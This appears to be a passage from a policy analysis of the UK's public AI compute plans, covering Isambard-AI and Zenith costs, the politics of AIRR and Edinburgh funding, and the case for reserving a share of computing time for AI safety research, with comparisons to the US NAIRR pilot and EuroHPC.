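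British power shortages will barely slow the frontier labs, which mostly build elsewhere. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. Grid delays in Britain could therefore widen the gap between British universities and the labs.

Isambard-AI cost £225 million, including five years of electricity and staff, for about 21 exaflops, or nearly £11 million per exaflop. The government has £1 billion for another 399 exaflops, or about £2.5 million each, so new machines would have to deliver compute for less than a quarter of Isambard-AI's price per exaflop.

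That may be possible. Zenith cost £36 million, about a sixth of Isambard-AI's budget, and seems to provide a similar amount of compute. However, Zenith's price may not include its running costs, and Cambridge already had a site and an experienced team. The budget for the 2030 machine also has to cover several years of unpredictable chip prices.

Political support is harder to forecast than either power or prices. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of the Conservatives' computing plans (£800 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer and £500 million for the AIRR), arguing that its predecessor had never set the money aside. Salmon describes the dispute over Edinburgh's funding as protracted. Ministers revived the Edinburgh project within a year, but universities can't recruit staff or plan long studies around a machine whose funding can change with each budget.

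The department that wrote the current plan no longer exists. Officials have labelled the roadmap a policy of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", although that government's successor has not announced that it is dropping the target. The UK government expected annual spending on the AIRR to pass £300 million in 2029, and the next general election must be held by August of that year, so a new government could cancel the most expensive part before it is finished.

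### Whether other countries reserve time for safety

The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It gives American researchers free use of government computers and donated commercial services. Its first call for projects covered research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. None of UKRI's published AIRR calls has had safety as its subject, so the US went further in this respect, though a single call does not give safety research a permanent share of the computing time.

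The UK has joined EuroHPC, a partnership through which European countries share supercomputers. British researchers can already use some of its machines, including its "AI factories", which combine computing with support for AI developers. The UK government names AI safety among the fields where international collaboration matters, but it does not mention any European computing time for safety research. British safety groups can also apply to EuroHPC, but they compete with applicants from the rest of Europe.

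The UK could reserve computing time for safety research without giving up much of the planned expansion. One per cent of a 420-exaflop AIRR would supply about 9 million GPU hours a year, more than UKRI had for all subjects combined in its 2026 open access call.
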